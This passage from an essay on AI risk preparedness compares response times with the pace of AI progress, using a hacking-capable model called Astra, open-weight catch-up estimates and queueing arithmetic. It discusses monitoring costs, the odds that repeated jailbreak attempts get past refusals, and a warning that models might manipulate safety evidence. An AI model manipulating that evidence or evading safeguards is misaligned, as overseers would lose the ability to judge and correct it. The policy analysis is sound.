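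Responses that depend on other organisations are slower still. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives a developer 90 days to fix one. If the developer meets that deadline, the team waits another 30 days for users to install the fix before publishing the details. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026, about a year after a state senator introduced the bill. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

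International agreement has been slowest of all. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed in November to start developing rules. Experts have two more years to draft them, and nobody has decided whether they will be binding.

The table compares these times with the recent pace of AI progress. The largest numbers give only a sense of scale, since the pace will not stay constant over such long periods.

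| Response | Time taken | Frontier gain at 14 ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Halting a model at OpenAI | 35 seconds | practically 0 |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 0.4 |
| From OpenAI's public warning about Astra to release | 27 days | 1 |
| Fixing a software flaw and installing the fix, under Project Zero's deadlines | up to 4 months | 5 |
| California's law on frontier AI | about 1 year | 14 |
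| The EU's duties for general-purpose AI | 4 years 4 months | 60 |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | 13 years of talks, plus 2 for a draft | 210 |

Defenders have to finish their work before attackers get a similar capability. One way to estimate that deadline is to measure how long open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, take to catch up with the leading closed ones. Once a developer releases the weights, it can't take them back, and users can remove the safeguards.

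In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed model in early December. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a gap of six to seven months for hacking in October. The two estimates use different benchmarks, and the hacking estimate is the better guide to when criminals could use a capability like Astra's. Even that gap leaves time for many software repairs but not for a new law.

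### Two deadlines for Astra

Astra gave different amounts of warning to OpenAI and to the people who maintain other companies' software. For each group, the time to spare is the warning time minus the detection delay and the response lead time.

OpenAI had to worry about what Astra might do during development, as well as what users might do with it later. The model already existed when tests showed that it might have Critical hacking skills, so the tests gave no warning before it could act inside the company. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company strengthened its controls and restarted a large training run on 28 August, 21 days after the announcement. The response was therefore about three weeks late, and in the meantime OpenAI paused work that did not yet meet its new security requirements.

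The amount of warning depends on which event counts as the first sign. If OpenAI should have treated its February rating of High as a credible sign that Critical was coming, it had about six months' warning, and a three-week response would have left more than five months to spare. The framework did provide notice, but the stricter security level took effect only when the tests could no longer rule out Critical.

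Software maintainers outside OpenAI had more time. If open-weight models match Astra's hacking skills 6.5 months after its release, attackers could download such a model by about the third week of March 2027. Maintainers would then have 7.4 months of warning, counting from 7 August. The table assumes that a maintainer needs four months to fix a flaw and get the fix installed.

| Case (months) | Warning time | Detection delay | Response lead time | Time to spare |
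|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, danger during development | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Maintainer who acts on the August announcement | 7.4 | 0 | 4 | +3.4 |
| Maintainer who reviews AI risks every quarter | 7.4 | 3 | 4 | +0.4 |
| Maintainer who acts at once, if open models catch up in 3 months | 3.9 | 0 | 4 | −0.1 |

A quarterly review uses up almost all the spare time. If open models caught up in hacking as quickly as Raschka found they had overall, even starting immediately would be slightly too late. These cases also assume that someone has already found the flaw. Maintainers who must search for it first need longer, though a capable model can help them.

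Some attackers may not have to wait for an open-weight model. When testers tried to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each of ten attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards that can block them. But if an attacker did get through, the maintainer's warning time would have ended with the September release, about three months before a four-month repair could be finished.

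### When three responses become necessary at once

Suppose the same team needs three months to respond to each of three new capabilities. If the capabilities arrive three months apart, the team finishes each response when the next capability arrives. If all three arrive together, two have to wait while the team responds to the first.

| Response | Finished after arrival, if a quarter apart (months) | Finished after arrival, if all at once (months) |
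|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 3 | 6 |
| Third | 3 | 9 |

The team does nine months of work in either case, but if the dangers arrive together, the last one it addresses goes three times as long without a finished response. Finishing the most urgent response first is better than dividing the team equally among the three, because with an equal split all of them would take nine months.

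Real arrivals aren't evenly spaced, and random timing causes delays even without clustering. If new responses became necessary at random, once every four months on average, each would wait an average of 4.5 months before the team could start on it. If they came in groups of three, with one group a year on average, the average wait would rise to 16.5 months, even though the total amount of work would be the same. A team that can handle the average number of new capabilities can therefore fall far behind if they cluster.

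OpenAI had a queue of this kind in August. After the Hugging Face incident, engineers had to check its research projects one by one before work on them could resume, and many projects involving Astra stayed paused until they met the new security standard. The company put safety and alignment work at the front of the queue.

The Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible Critical rating came within weeks of each other but called for much the same response, since better isolation and monitoring helped with both. Other pairs of dangers have less in common. Detecting a new pathogen and repairing an industrial controller, for example, require different people and equipment.

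### Ways to gain time, and what they cost

Starting earlier is the most direct remedy. At 14 ECI points a year, lowering a threshold by 7 points gives six more months to prepare. OpenAI did something similar in December 2025 by assuming that new models might be High, which didn't require an exact number. Starting earlier leads to more false alarms, which are also a problem for the method for detecting a speed-up in AI progress. If progress slows, companies may also inconvenience users for a long time to prevent a danger that hasn't arrived.

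Astra's safeguards can cause that kind of inconvenience. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that they might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and stop it, including work unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but when a program uses the model directly, they stop the task. Defenders could lose time when they are trying to repair software before attackers catch up.

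Broader testing makes it less likely that a capability will arrive unnoticed. If a model makes a large gain in coding, a developer could test its biology, hacking and research skills right away instead of waiting for the scheduled dates. But more tests also produce more false alarms. If ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. The 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a preliminary assessment and a comprehensive one. Splitting the testing this way can keep costs down if the preliminary assessment doesn't miss much.

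Tests also need to be replaced. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had known about. If many skills improve together, evaluators may have to replace several tests at once, and the people who can write good tests are likely to be the same ones checking the new model.

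Preparing responses in advance avoids some of this rush. Anthropic plans to extend the protections it already uses against simpler chemical and biological weapons to cover the most likely routes to novel ones. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a brief "defender's window" in which AI can help people repair their systems before attackers have the same abilities. The company asks governments to invest in defence now and to secure older systems that have been weak for decades.

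This remedy seems especially well suited to clusters, because a system for distributing software fixes quickly is useful whichever model finds the flaws. But general preparations use resources even when nothing happens. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watched. If total computing power is fixed, that leaves about 17% less for the activity. Such preparations may also do nothing against a threat nobody expected.

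AI could also shorten response times. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, which would let defence speed up along with attack. Anthropic warns that relying on models for safety assessments is risky, because by the time they can automate AI research, they might also produce much of the evidence people use to judge them, and might be able to manipulate it. Human specialists would still have to check the most important findings, so some delay would remain.

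Slower development leaves more time for every response, but a company that slows down alone gains limited time. If it holds back a capability for six months and a rival is three months behind, the capability is delayed by at most three months. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It doesn't think this has happened yet and would still strongly consider pausing to make its own models safer. The argument is stronger against a long pause by one company than against a few weeks' delay to fix a known problem, as with Astra.

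A joint pause would avoid much of this difficulty if the companies could agree on one. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman discussed coordinating a pause with rivals, but that agreement might be hard to reach. In its policy paper, OpenAI favours both cooperation between companies and government action, including ways to monitor what each developer does.

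Slower releases can also make clustering worse if a company keeps training between them, because each release then brings a larger gain. A pause in training can have a similar effect if the company resumes with all the new chips and methods that accumulated during the pause. To give people more time without creating a larger jump, a developer would need to let evaluators test intermediate versions and give defenders access in stages. OpenAI did part of this when it offered Astra's advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and later to more people working on defence.
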